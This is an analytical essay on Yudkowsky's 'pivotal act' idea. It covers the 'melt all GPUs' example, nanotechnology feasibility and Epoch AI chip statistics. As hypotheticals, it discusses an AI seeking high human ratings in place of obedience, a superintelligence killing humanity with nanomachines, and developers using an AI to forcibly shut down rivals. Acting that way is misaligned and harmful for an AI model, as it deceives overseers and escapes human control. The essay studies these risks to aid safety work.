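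Raemon thought this was an overreaction. Arbital was never really finished, and Yudkowsky seemed to have been writing background reading there for a community he hoped to build. Raemon, not Yudkowsky, had shown the entry to LessWrong's readers. The term exists only because Yudkowsky thought the idea was important, so Raemon found it strange to refuse to learn what Yudkowsky meant by it.

Anyone assessing Yudkowsky's claim that humanity needs a pivotal act has to use his meaning of the term, even if few people settled on it. If the term covers any five-year delay, the claim becomes much weaker than the one he made, and refuting it doesn't refute his. Another commenter thought that all attempts to keep the meaning of jargon fixed would fail, and recommended that writers say at first mention that they intend the technical meaning. That is probably the best advice available.

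### Recognising one in advance

Nobody can check the billion-year criterion or calculate the probabilities beforehand, so people can fail to recognize a pivotal plan or be sure that a plan is pivotal when it isn't. Mayer describes being pivotal as a property of a plan in relation to the world, which the planner may misjudge. Similarly, whether a chess move wins is a fact about the board, but the player has to choose before finding out.

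In response, Mayer favours simple, abstract plans because people can picture and judge the state of the world they lead to. His example is uploading one person, who would run a million times faster than a human brain, make copies of themselves, and be able to read and rewrite their own mind. He thinks this person could probably either gain enough control to prevent catastrophe or solve alignment.

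Even so, Mayer had left out the question of whom to upload. When a commenter raised it, he said there were fewer than ten people he would be really confident in uploading. He also worried that a lone upload might go insane from loneliness. This seems reasonable, since at a million times normal speed, one day outside would last more than 2,700 years for the upload.

Mayer thinks planners misjudge for two reasons. In ordinary life, it makes sense to plan roughly and correct the plan later, so people get used to assuming they can make things work out. This fails when the result depends on governments they don't control. People also predict how a government will react by imagining what they would do in its place, often without noticing. Mayer suspected that the failed-takeover story rested on both mistakes.

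A participant in another debate about pivotal acts asked what evidence could show beforehand that the plan's assumptions about the world are true and that the act would succeed. They suggested, as one option, choosing an act that is pivotal if the assumptions are true and fails harmlessly if they are false.

How sure someone needs to be depends heavily on what they expect to happen otherwise. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an act raises the chance of a good outcome to 90 percent if its assumptions hold and reduces it to zero if they don't. If $c$ is the chance that they hold, the act improves the odds when

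$$0.9\,c > P_0.$$

Someone who puts $P_0$ at 10 percent should think the gamble worthwhile if $c$ is above about 11 percent, while someone who puts it at 60 percent needs $c$ to be above 67 percent. So the most pessimistic people will be the most willing to act on weak evidence, and their pessimism is hard to check. The calculation also leaves out any harm the act does to people. If failure is harmless, it leaves the odds at $P_0$, so any chance of success is an improvement for optimists and pessimists alike.

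### Whether there is a threshold at all

The commenter on Raemon's post who called the cut-off artificial wanted people to stop using the term. They thought it encouraged a search for heroic actions, which are mostly not how people make complex systems safe. They accepted that heroics sometimes work. For example, firefighters can save a reactor by bringing emergency cooling, and armed men could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting the plant down safely. But most of a nuclear plant's safety comes from its many layers of protection, and the commenter expected the same of AI.

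The critic also called the concept a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder to solve. They challenged readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, defended the term. The lack of past examples did not trouble him because he regards AGI as unprecedented. He also disagreed that the tidy problem was harder, and thought that having to describe a concrete sequence of events only makes the difficulty easier to see. In his view, members of the effective altruism movement had mostly erred by staying vague, which lets them avoid making real plans and facing tradeoffs. He saw no smooth process leading from 2022 to a very good future without major deliberate actions along the way.

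The critic replied that this combined two claims. They found it highly implausible that no smooth path to safety exists, but plausible that smooth paths exist and humanity won't take one without significant deliberate effort. They expected some of the steering to come from profit, culture and useful theory, possibly without any single event that looked important at the time. Someone can accept the second claim without accepting that the effort must come in a single large act.

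Another worry was that drawing one sharp distinction leads people to draw others. Once they decide that strong systems can perform pivotal acts and weak ones can't, they also decide that tools for understanding weak systems won't help with strong ones, until they treat hardly anything as a matter of degree. *Continuity Assumptions* lists such distinctions in a table, including pivotal acts versus weak acts, and systems that could help solve alignment but would kill you by default versus systems that could do neither. If the divides were this sharp, methods that work on one side would usually fail on the other. But a sharp divide in one dimension doesn't imply sharp divides in others, so finding the idea of a pivotal act useful doesn't show that today's alignment techniques will stop working.

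Raemon replied that people who dislike the framing should avoid the term rather than water it down, but he did not defend the all-or-nothing cut-off. He thought the framing captured something important, that humanity has to leave the acute risk period somehow. He argued that many vague plans sound helpful but wouldn't get humanity out of that period, and that many of them wouldn't work even in combination. The critic agreed that it was worth asking what safe end state a plan leads to, but still disagreed that small changes generally fail to add up.

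They might both be right, depending on what the small changes leave uncovered. Suppose that each of $k$ safety measures independently stops 90 percent of the danger it applies to, but that a share $u$ of the danger comes from projects that none of the measures reaches. The share of the original danger that remains is

$$u + (1-u)\,(0.1)^k.$$

If $u$ is zero, three measures leave one part in a thousand of the risk, and nobody needs a heroic act. If $u$ is 30 percent, three measures leave just over 30 percent, and thirty leave almost exactly as much. People should then look for something that reduces $u$, and one act that did so could be worth more than all the additional measures.

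A commenter on Mayer's post similarly objected that the term implies, without justification, that removing the risk takes a single action, and that this makes it sound authoritarian to people in real-world politics. Mayer answered that anyone can give a sequence of actions one name. A plan of many small steps over decades can then be a pivotal act, as long as it saves humanity with very high probability. This would seem to include even the separate acts of many institutions that Critch describes in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, if they were reliable enough.

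That last condition is stricter than Arbital's. An act that raised humanity's chances from 10 to 60 percent would improve them drastically, but it would not save humanity with very high probability. Long plans have trouble meeting Mayer's condition if every step is necessary. A plan with eighty necessary steps, each with an independent 99 percent chance of success, has only a 45 percent chance of succeeding. Eighty measures that each help on their own do not have this problem, so anyone who proposes a long list of small acts should say whether all of them are necessary or each helps on its own.

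## What the example of melting all GPUs was chosen to show

Many people know only one example of a pivotal act, in which an AI builds microscopic machines that spread across the world and melt every GPU. Yudkowsky chose it because he thinks it is about as powerful and shocking as a real pivotal act would be, but a bad enough plan that he can honestly disown it.

### What Yudkowsky said

Yudkowsky introduced the example in his first conversation with Ngo, right after arguing that the first builders of AGI would have to use it to stop everybody else. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, he says that no act powerful enough to qualify as pivotal is inside the Overton window, the range of proposals people can make in public without others dismissing them as unacceptable. He therefore describes a stand-in, in which somebody builds self-replicating nanosystems (molecular-scale machines), releases them into the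 open air, and uses them "(only) to melt all GPUs".

He adds that this would be the wrong act to choose because it would take far too much alignment work. He doesn't name the act he has in mind, which he thinks is easier to align but is also outside the Overton window. If anybody asks how he dares to suggest melting all GPUs, he can truthfully answer that he doesn't plan to do it.

*AGI Ruin* repeats the example nine months later, with "burn" in place of "melt". Yudkowsky adds that it is a "mild overestimate" of the power and machine intelligence that a pivotal act would need. He also uses it to question anyone with an alignment proposal, asking how the proposal could be used to align a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world.

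"Melt all GPUs" is short for a lasting ban that begins with destroying the existing GPUs. Destruction alone would not meet his own standard, because people would rebuild, as they would if every chip factory were destroyed. In discussing those factories, he said that machines would meet the standard if they melted the GPU farms and also prevented anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. This would suspend AGI development until somebody chose to lift the ban.

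*We should think about the pivotal act again*, a post written after the release of OpenAI's GPT-5, treats burning all GPUs as the act Yudkowsky envisaged and asks what would stop people from building new ones. In the fuller version of the example, the machines would stop them. The post also objects that the idea concentrates on hardware and neglects people and power structures. The fuller version seems more vulnerable to this objection than the slogan, because whoever controls the machines would be policing the world's computers for as long as the ban lasted.

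### The political half of the example

Yudkowsky uses the example to show how politically unacceptable a pivotal act would be, as well as how powerful. People looking for a pivotal act prefer ideas that sound reasonable, but he thinks all such ideas are too weak. A shocking example makes it harder to reject a candidate merely for being shocking.

Listeners seem to miss this half more easily. In a later exchange, Yudkowsky said that even if somebody solved alignment, they would still have to do something pivotal in a world whose governments would not understand why it was necessary. He didn't know how to solve that problem, but it looked much less impossible to him than alignment. The reader he was answering had not realised that Yudkowsky's idea of a pivotal act included a serious political difficulty, and suggested that he mention it more often. They worried that even if a miracle solved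 alignment, humanity might still fail because nobody had worked on the politics.

Yudkowsky's claim in *AGI Ruin* that all known pivotal acts are outside the Overton window seems too strong, even for the acts he lists on Arbital. One of them is making some people far more intelligent than anyone alive today. That would certainly be controversial, but people discuss it openly, and it doesn't destroy anyone's property. The claim fits better if it covers only acts that could stop rival projects within a few months. The window can also move, and MIRI has since argued publicly for a treaty.

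### Why it would be a bad plan

Most of the difficulty is in melting only GPUs. Yudkowsky has said that machines able to find and melt every GPU farm could probably be told to melt other things without much extra work. The machines would need to search the whole surface of the Earth, leave people and vital infrastructure unharmed, and cope with everything else outdoors, including bacteria.

There would be little room for mistakes, as some invented numbers show. A machine that copies itself needs only forty doublings to become about a trillion machines. If each one judges one object a minute and wrongly decides to melt it one time in a billion, together they make about a thousand mistakes a minute, or well over a million a day, some of them in hospitals. Engineers normally lower an error rate by testing a machine and fixing the errors they find, but here they would need to test the machines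 under realistic conditions without releasing them.

They would also have to tell the machines exactly what to melt. One sceptic asked how a swarm would know what a computer is, and imagined an order to destroy anything that performs more than $10^{15}$ operations per second, "except humans, of course". The exception was a joke, but some estimates do put the computing power of a human brain at around that figure.

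Another sceptic argued that the AI would have to understand people. A government might send soldiers or missiles against the team that had released the machines, and the AI could hardly defend the team without predicting what humans would do. A defender of the idea replied that the team could leave first. The AI might design a rocket and a Moon base with ten years of supplies, which would require it to think about little besides physics in a small volume of space. The sceptic was partly persuaded, but thought "melt the GPUs" was a very bad description of an act that involved all this.

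Yudkowsky would prefer an AI that thinks only about nanotechnology and a single use for it, and not about AI design, its programmers or any other minds. If it started to think about those, an alarm would go off and the developers would abandon the whole line of research. He still expects this to fail, but thinks it would give humanity better odds than the alternatives. A task inside one building would suit such an AI much better than a hunt across the planet, where it would keep encountering people.

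Doing the work in a laboratory doesn't always make an act easier to align overall, though. Arbital's example of uploading researchers can be done in a laboratory, where a mistake harms the people in the scanner and the operators can stop. But the AI has to learn a lot about brains, which brings it closer to the subject Yudkowsky most wants to keep it away from.

### Why the overestimate has to be mild

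The minimal pivotal act is the one that demands the least dangerous capability and the least alignment. Let $M$ be the level of power it requires, and let $E$ be the level required to melt all GPUs. Yudkowsky needs

$$M < E,$$

with the gap between them fairly small.

If $E$ were equal to $M$, melting all GPUs would itself be the minimal pivotal act. Anyone who accepted the rest of Yudkowsky's argument ought to recommend it, and he could no longer reassure people by saying that he doesn't. *AGI Ruin* points this out in a parenthesis. If $E$ were far above $M$, he could easily disown the example, but it would tell people very little about how capable an AI they need, because an AI far too weak to melt the world's GPUs might still be able to save the world.

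This treats difficulty as a single quantity, which simplifies what he said in 2021. He told Ngo that the power level seemed about right, but rejected the example because there were too many details to align. His denial therefore holds if some other act needs no more power and less alignment, even if the example doesn't overestimate the power required.

In both versions, though, his denial depends on there being a better act. If the one he has in mind didn't work and nobody could find another, melting the GPUs might be the best option left. He would then have to give up either his denial or his claim that humanity needs a pivotal act.

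### Putting the question to a proposal

Ngo expected people to use early AGI to produce a very large amount of training data that rewards AIs for following human instructions. He thought such training might make obedience about as strong in an AI as the survival instinct is in people. People override that instinct fairly often, but he considered obedience of that strength a pretty good starting point. Suppose a company adopts this as its alignment method, and someone asks how it would align a system that could shut down all the world's GPUs.

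The training data would consist of instructions that people can give and results that they can check, such as a document summary or a bug fix. An AI that can only do jobs like these may be perfectly obedient, but it can't shut down the GPUs. To do that, it would have to design and direct the machines, which it never practised in training. *AGI Ruin* points out that nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs, because other people would notice. The company is therefore relying on obedience to carry over from small jobs that people can check to an enormous one that they can't.

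Yudkowsky doubts that training an AI to obey will make it want to obey. When Ngo mentioned the survival instinct, Yudkowsky asked sarcastically whether he meant something as strong as the human instinct to maximise genetic fitness explicitly, which hardly anyone has. Evolution selected very hard for leaving descendants, but it produced people who want food and sex and who invented contraception. Yudkowsky expects hard training to have the same kind of effect on an AI, which would come to want something that went along with obedience during training. Ngo said the candidate people usually discuss is doing whatever earns a high rating from humans. This is difficult to tell apart from obedience on a small job, but when the raters don't understand the job, an AI that wants high ratings has no reason to do what they actually want.

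Ngo reasonably replied that our ancestors could not understand genetic fitness, so it isn't surprising that evolution didn't lead them to pursue it directly. An AI that has learned from human writing presumably can understand obedience, which might make obedience easier to instill.

To answer the question about GPUs, the company has to argue that its safety method would work at the level of a pivotal act, and good behaviour on small jobs is not enough to show that. The question doesn't settle who is right, because Shah, who thinks imperfect safety measures might hold up to that level, could answer that the method might well work.

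The test is also fair only for people who accept its premise. Someone who expects governments to stop careless projects doesn't need an AI that can shut down the world's GPUs. They might want a method that keeps ordinary AI assistants safe, and it would be odd to reject that method because it can't also make a GPU shutdown safe. Even on Yudkowsky's view, a method that narrowly fails the test could still be good enough, because he says the example asks for slightly more than necessary.

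### Nanotechnology as a tool and as a weapon

In the GPU example, Yudkowsky uses nanotechnology to stand for a kind of engineering ability that is extremely dangerous but, he hopes, less dangerous than the alternatives. He explained this when Ngo proposed a different pivotal act, having an AI make progress on alignment faster than humans can. He replied that such an AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology "in tremendous detail". He thought both were more dangerous than engineering nanosystems, so it would make more sense to do some other pivotal act first, with less advanced alignment methods.

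This surprised Ngo, because alignment research seemed to him to be about solving intellectual problems rather than achieving things in the world. Yudkowsky answered that everything an AI outputs affects the world, whatever its programmers call the task. He worried about a powerful mind thinking about subjects in which dangerous strategies are easy to find. He guessed that the first usable alignment method would consist almost entirely of keeping the AI from thinking about such subjects unless it had to.

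*AGI Ruin* also uses nanotechnology in a separate argument about how an AI might kill everyone. In its example, an AI gets unwitting people to help it make the first components and ends up with microscopic machines that kill all humans at once. Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound, arguing that a superintelligence could do at least this much and might well think of something better.

The technology appears in one argument as a weapon, which is supposed to be the least that a hostile superintelligence could manage, and in the other as GPU-melting machines, which are supposed to be slightly more than a careful project would need. Showing that an AI could never build such machines would therefore damage the two arguments differently.

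### What the physics rests on

The idea of such machines comes mainly from K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer who worked out the physics in a 1991 doctoral thesis and a textbook the following year. Chemists normally mix substances and let the molecules collide at random. Drexler proposed tiny mechanical arms that would put each reactive molecule exactly where it should go, a method called mechanosynthesis. A factory built this way could build other factories, so their number would grow quickly.

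Yudkowsky thinks that living cells and known physics already show that molecular assemblers are possible. Proteins fold into shape largely through weak forces, while a designed machine could use strong covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, throughout. He expects such machines to surpass bacteria as aeroplanes surpass birds. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, argued in a public dispute with Drexler from 2001 to 2003 that basic physical principles make these assemblers impossible.

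*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, by a computational physicist, describes what happened when people tried to build such machines. The title refers to Yudkowsky's name for the machines in his story, which comes from diamondoids, a family of strong, cage-shaped molecules. In the early 2000s, a research group called the Nanofactory Collaboration planned to have factories on sale by 2030. Almost all of its members were theorists. One of their papers simulated a tool that would place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface and let go. The physicist compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each brick, gluing the brick to the wall and then ripping your hand away. In the simulation, a tool with a germanium tip failed four times out of five, and one with a silicon tip failed every time. A later paper claimed that the germanium tool worked reliably in a better simulation, which the physicist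 found hard to believe. The tools also tended to stick to each other.

The project's only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and got only a few poor images of its surface. It then switched to silicon, which was much easier, and used mechanical force to operate a tiny switch. Moriarty told the physicist that Yudkowsky's scenario was a very long way off. Other researchers have since demonstrated mechanosynthesis that both adds and removes material, so the field is still active, but this is still nothing like a factory that copies itself. The physicist guessed that such factories would take at least sixty years at the current rate, if they ever came, whereas Yudkowsky had guessed in 1999 that they would arrive by 2010.

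*Grey goo is unlikely* considers how such machines might differ from living things and finds problems with these differences. Many 3D printers work by melting material, for example, but a microscopic machine can't keep one part of itself much hotter than the rest. A machine made of rare elements would have trouble finding enough of them to copy itself outdoors. Even algae and bacteria often stop growing because they run out of iron.

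One commenter under the physicist's post thought all this missed the main question, which was whether a million superintelligences could do the job within a few years. The commenter guessed about a 50 percent chance of some extremely powerful kind of nanofactory, but only about 5 percent for one made of diamondoid. The physicist agreed that machines more impressive than bacteria were very probably possible in principle, but doubted that even a million superintelligences could build Drexler's kind in a few years, because experiments were the likely bottleneck. If the AIs relied on people in laboratories, the work would go at human speed, and if they wanted automated laboratories, somebody would have to build those first. The commenter thought a million superintelligences with an obedient nation to help them could do that in a year or two.

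Yudkowsky gives the first builders of AGI between three months and two years, and they would be using a single, barely trustworthy system that they deliberately kept as weak as they could. If a whole nation with a million superintelligences would have even odds of success, a cautious team in a hurry should have considerably worse odds. Melting all GPUs may therefore require much more than Yudkowsky thinks.

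### If nobody can build the machines

The argument for a pivotal act depends on the claim that many actors will be able to build dangerous AGI soon after the first one does, not on any particular machine. Yudkowsky's question for alignment proposals is only about shutting down the GPUs and doesn't mention nanotechnology either. Replying to critics of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, the physicist said that the post investigated only one method and was never presented as a debunking of AI risk as a whole.

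If molecular machines are out of reach, the first builders are probably worse off by Yudkowsky's reasoning. They would need some other way to stop everybody else, and the obvious ones involve breaking into computers or influencing governments. An AI that did either would have to think hard about software or human minds. One attraction of nanotechnology was that an AI working on it might not have to. One reader asked how Yudkowsky knew that anyone could design the technology for a pivotal act without thinking about minds.

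If nanotechnology is infeasible, a hostile AI would also lose its most dramatic weapon. Another reader replied to such objections that a superintelligence could kill the great majority of people with existing weapons. But then the objection from AI Impacts would apply, and the AI would first have to build robots to replace the people who kept it running. The danger would arrive more slowly and visibly, giving governments a better chance to respond before anyone attempted a pivotal act. This weakens Yudkowsky's case for urgency, but if he is right about the urgency anyway, the first builders would have a harder task without nanotechnology.

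### What the stand-in costs

Only people Yudkowsky has confided in can check the act he actually has in mind. He has revealed that it involves nanotechnology, that it is simpler and less fraught than taking apart all GPUs, and that the public would find it unacceptable. This is not enough to estimate $M$, so readers have to take his word that the overestimate is mild. He may have good reasons for not saying more, since a description might cause a scandal or tempt somebody to try the act with an AI that isn't ready for it.

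But secrecy also protects the act from criticism. Within a few exchanges, readers of the GPU example had asked how the machines would recognise a computer and how the AI could avoid modelling people. The secret act may have equally serious faults that nobody has had a chance to find. One commenter accepted that MIRI might have a workable plan too dangerous to publish, but said outsiders also have to put some probability on MIRI deluding itself.

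The denial doesn't reassure everybody. One reader said Yudkowsky was in effect telling people not to worry because he only favoured something similarly extreme, and asked whether this had ever calmed anyone. Another reader said it had calmed them, because using a stand-in makes it clear that the discussion is theoretical. The first reader's argument seems stronger. Anyone who objects to a small group forcibly changing the world will also object to the secret act, even if they hear that it is more practical. Yudkowsky has also compared the people he reassures this way to indignant children, which is unlikely to persuade them.

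Vivid details are easy for critics to attack. According to *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, Émile Torres, a prominent critic of effective altruism, has cited the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" as a reason to dismiss AI risk. Yudkowsky later said that he had mostly switched to "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people worry that there is no known way to assemble diamond. The physicist thought the new term was worse, since ordinary bacteria are full of covalent bonds and nobody could look up what Yudkowsky meant.

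Other people take the example as advice. One commenter feared that after reading so often about burning all GPUs, somebody might try it with an AI that was neither aligned nor powerful enough, and do terrible damage. The commenter added that the example could encourage a race, since developers would worry that a rival who built powerful AI first would burn their GPUs.

At effective altruism and rationality events, Critch has several times heard somebody say that an AI company should melt all the chip factories as soon as it has AGI. When he pressed them, some said they didn't really want this. But at least a dozen others told him in earnest that AGI companies should forcibly shut down their competitors because nobody else would. His main objection to such plans is what holding that intention for years would do to a company, and most of these people did not seem to have considered it. He also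 worries that as advanced AI becomes real, people who overhear the jokes may not realise that the speaker is exaggerating.

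## How much power the example stands for

Yudkowsky uses the GPU example to indicate a level of power but doesn't quantify it. That level is easier to estimate in three parts. Reach is the share of capable actors and hardware that the act affects. Duration is how long it takes anyone to get back to where the leaders were before the act. Capability is how able an AI has to be to achieve that reach for that long. Public statistics on chips and AI models help a good deal in estimating reach and duration, but hardly at all in estimating capability.

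The split suits acts that stop other people. Uploading fifty researchers doesn't affect any rival's hardware, so it has no reach in this sense. Its power depends on how much thinking the researchers can finish before somebody catches up.

### The hardware an act would have to reach

*AI Chip Sales*, a public database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates the world's stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia GPU that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. A newer chip that can perform 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations a second counts as 2.3 H100s.

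By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the stock had tripled within the year. Chips take weeks or months to install, so perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported slightly slower growth in computing capacity, 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the total sold would reach about 50 million by the end of 2026. These figures are approximate, since most of the database's 90 percent confidence intervals span a factor of about two.

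Taken literally, "all GPUs" is also the wrong category. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, Nvidia's chips provide about two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, which aren't GPUs, so machines that melted only GPUs could leave nearly a third of the capacity intact, about as much as the whole world had a year earlier. The phrase also includes the graphics cards in gaming computers, which Epoch AI leaves out because it counts only dedicated AI chips. For the example to work, "GPUs" has to mean any hardware on which somebody could build a dangerous AI.

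Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the stock at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. But owners and users are often different, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for five leading developers in December 2025:

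| Developer | H100-equivalents in use |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million |

Together they used about 6 million, or less than 40 percent of the chips running if the total was 16 million. An act that stopped all five would therefore leave more than half of the world's AI hardware running. Much of that hardware runs smaller developers' models or the systems that select social media posts and advertisements, but its owners could put it to other uses. Rivals already rent computing power to each other. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to rent an entire data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from the company that trains Grok.

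Hardware may become more concentrated. Epoch AI works through a case in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's computing power, and their computing power quadruples each year while the world's total triples. They would have about 80 percent within five years. An act that affected only those two companies would then reach most of the hardware it needed to, at least until someone else acquired the chips.

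Even destroying 99 percent of GPUs might not be enough. One percent of the stock at the end of 2025 is 200,000 H100-equivalents. Anyone who gathered all the surviving chips would have nearly twice the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2023, nine months after it released GPT-4, when it had about 103,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought even more than 200,000 into China by the end of 2025 despite American export controls, between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

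### How fast the hardware would return

Suppose that the stock normally grows by a factor $g$ each year, that every AI chip disappears, and that the factories carry on. Over the next year they would add $g-1$ times the old stock. If those chips arrived at an even pace, the time needed to replace everything would be

$$t \approx \frac{1}{g-1} \text{ years}.$$

With $g$ at 3, that is six months. The estimate is slightly too short at today's growth rates, because production rises during the year, so most of the new chips come in the second half. Replacement would take $\ln 2/\ln g$ years if output kept growing smoothly at its old rate, or $1/\ln g$ years if output stayed at its level on the day of the loss.

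| Yearly growth factor of the stock | Chips arrive evenly | Output keeps growing | Output stays level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 months | 7.5 months | 11 months |
| 2.6 | 7.5 months | 9 months | 13 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| 1.5 | 24 months | 21 months | 30 months |

The lower rows matter because present growth may not last. The computing power that manufacturers added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, but Epoch AI finds it has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since. There are some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant. Annual spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching a trillion dollars in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. It can't keep rising by 70 percent a year for long unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

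A real recovery would probably take longer than the table suggests, because the calculation assumes that the factories, electricity supply and customers are unharmed and that frightened governments don't restrict the new chips. But even if such damage or restrictions doubled the recovery time, destroying every AI chip once would, at the current growth rate, set the hardware back by about two years at most.

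So most of the example's power has to come from prevention. When $g$ is above 2, the factories would produce more computing power in the first year than the machines had destroyed. If the stock started at 20 million H100-equivalents and grew 2.6-fold, they would add 32 million. The machines would have to stop the production of these chips or melt them, and do the same for a larger number the next year, unless manufacturers gave up.

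### Software that needs less hardware

A permanent limit on hardware would still weaken with time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computation. Suppose that an act holds the world's computing power at one hundredth of its present level, and that the computation needed for a given result falls by a factor $e$ each year. Better software makes up the loss after

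$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln e} \text{ years}.$$

| Assumed efficiency gain per year | Time to make up a hundredfold loss |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years |

It is hard to say which row is closest to the truth. One way to estimate the rate is to compare the computation used to train two models that perform equally well. Epoch AI scores models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, and estimates the computation used to train some of those models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, both score about 142, but DeepSeek's model took roughly an eighth of the computation.

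An eightfold gain in three months would amount to several thousandfold a year, which is absurd as a rate of progress, so some of the difference must come from other causes. Anthropic may have trained its model less economically, DeepSeek may have learned from the outputs of stronger models, and both scores are uncertain by several points. This kind of comparison can give a high or a low rate depending on which pair of models is chosen.

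The delay to AGI is also longer than the time needed to make up the loss, because the limit both shrinks hardware and stops it from growing. Suppose, as an invented figure, that dangerous AGI requires a thousand times more effective computation than the best systems use today, counting both hardware and software gains. If hardware and efficiency each improve threefold a year, AGI arrives in about three years. With hardware held at one hundredth of today's level, software alone has to supply a factor of 100,000, which takes ten and a half years. If efficiency instead improves 60-fold a year, AGI is about sixteen months away without the limit and just under three years away with it. The act therefore delays AGI by more than seven years in the first case and about eighteen months in the second.

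All these calculations assume that research on efficiency continues at full speed, which is doubtful because researchers need computers to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used more of its research and development computing in 2024 for research and experiments than for the final training of its models. Researchers with a hundredth of the computers would have to run fewer or smaller experiments. If that halved the speed of progress, the 2.6 years in the table would become about five, and if it cut the speed to a tenth, about 26. A hardware limit would therefore last much longer if progress comes mostly from large experiments than if it comes mostly from clever ideas.

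### How quickly others catch up

Duration also depends on the leaders' head start, which Yudkowsky put at between three months and two years. The nearest measurable equivalent is the time open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, take to match the best closed models.

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had lagged by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index. Four months is close to the bottom of Yudkowsky's range. Other comparisons listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at about three months in October 2025, about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly in September 2026, and six to seven months on cyber skills in October 2026. Because these comparisons measure different abilities, they don't show that the gap is widening.

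The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also tested cyber skills. In mid-2026 it found that GLM-5.2, then the strongest open model in its tests, matched a closed model from four months earlier on short tasks and one from seven months earlier on longer exercises. Its previous internal evaluations had put the gap between open and closed models at six to ten months. The longer lag matters here because building or using AGI is presumably more like a long exercise than a short task.

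The leading companies are even closer to each other. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. If 8 points correspond to four months, this 2-point gap is about one month. On these figures, a second company would match the leader almost at once, and anyone with enough hardware could have a comparable model within about half a year.

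This may not be true of AGI. An index score measures how a model did on tests, and nobody knows what score, if any, marks the point at which a model could end the world. The lag is also measured from a model's release, so a company that kept an AGI secret for six months would be six months further ahead than the figures suggest. Its rivals would also have no model to imitate, and some of them may now be catching up by training on the outputs of the leaders' models.

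Scale could widen the gap as well. Epoch AI estimates that several leading open models took about $5 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train and that GPT-5 took around $6.6 \times 10^{25}$, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative. If AGI required far more computation than anything so far, followers would have to wait for better software or more chips. And if the first AGI greatly sped up its owner's research, the owner's lead might grow. But if AGI needed only a new idea, it could spread much faster than the chip figures imply. The measured lags make Yudkowsky's window look plausible for current AI, but they are weak evidence about a system that could do its own research.

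### Why lasting prevention takes more capability

Two acts can have the same reach and duration but require very different abilities. A treaty limiting computing power would aim for near-total reach over many years, but it would rely on inspectors and so might in principle need no advanced AI. Building machines to find and destroy the same hardware would require an AI far more capable than any that exists. Chip statistics can therefore suggest how large the job is, but not how intelligent an AI must be to do it.

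They do suggest that the job gets harder the longer it lasts. Yudkowsky's lasting ban would still let people use single GPUs. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model from December 2025, took about $4.2 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. An H100 can theoretically perform about $2 \times 10^{15}$ 8-bit operations a second. If it ran at a third of that speed in practice, training the model on a single chip would take about 200 years, even ignoring that the model wouldn't fit in the chip's memory.

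If efficiency tripled each year, the 200 years would shrink to one in a little under five years, or in about sixteen months if it rose 60-fold a year. The real times should be longer because people limited to single GPUs would make slower progress, though better chips would shorten them. Epoch AI reports that the performance of individual AI chips has improved about 1.6-fold a year since 2015.

DeepSeek-V3.2 is not AGI, and nobody knows whether one chip could ever train a system that is. Still, a limit that is safe in the first year of a ban may be too loose by the tenth. Whoever controlled the machines would have to lower it from time to time, and the machines would have to recognise chips designed after the ban began. People could also keep running any models they had already downloaded. In August 2025, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on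 a consumer graphics card match the best AI from a year or less earlier. If dangerous AGI followed the same pattern, a ban that came a year late would have to cover computers in people's homes.

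## Whether a weaker and safer act would be enough

Stopping every rival for years would take an AI far more capable than any in existence, and such an AI would be dangerous to build. People therefore keep looking for a pivotal weak act, one that would end the acute risk period but that an AI could perform while it was still passively safe (too weak to cause great harm, whatever its goals). Yudkowsky says no such act exists. His critics either hope to find one or doubt that humanity needs a pivotal act at all.

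### The argument that none exist

Yudkowsky scatters the argument over points 5, 7, 9 and 11 of *AGI Ruin*. Put together, it has four premises:

1. The act has to stop other people from building an AI that destroys the world, including people who would rather carry on.
2. If people could do this without advanced AI, they could do it today. They can't, because the people they need to stop are about as capable as they are.
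3. The AI therefore has to do something its makers could not have worked out for themselves.
4. An AI that can do that is not passively safe, because the same ability would let it do great harm.

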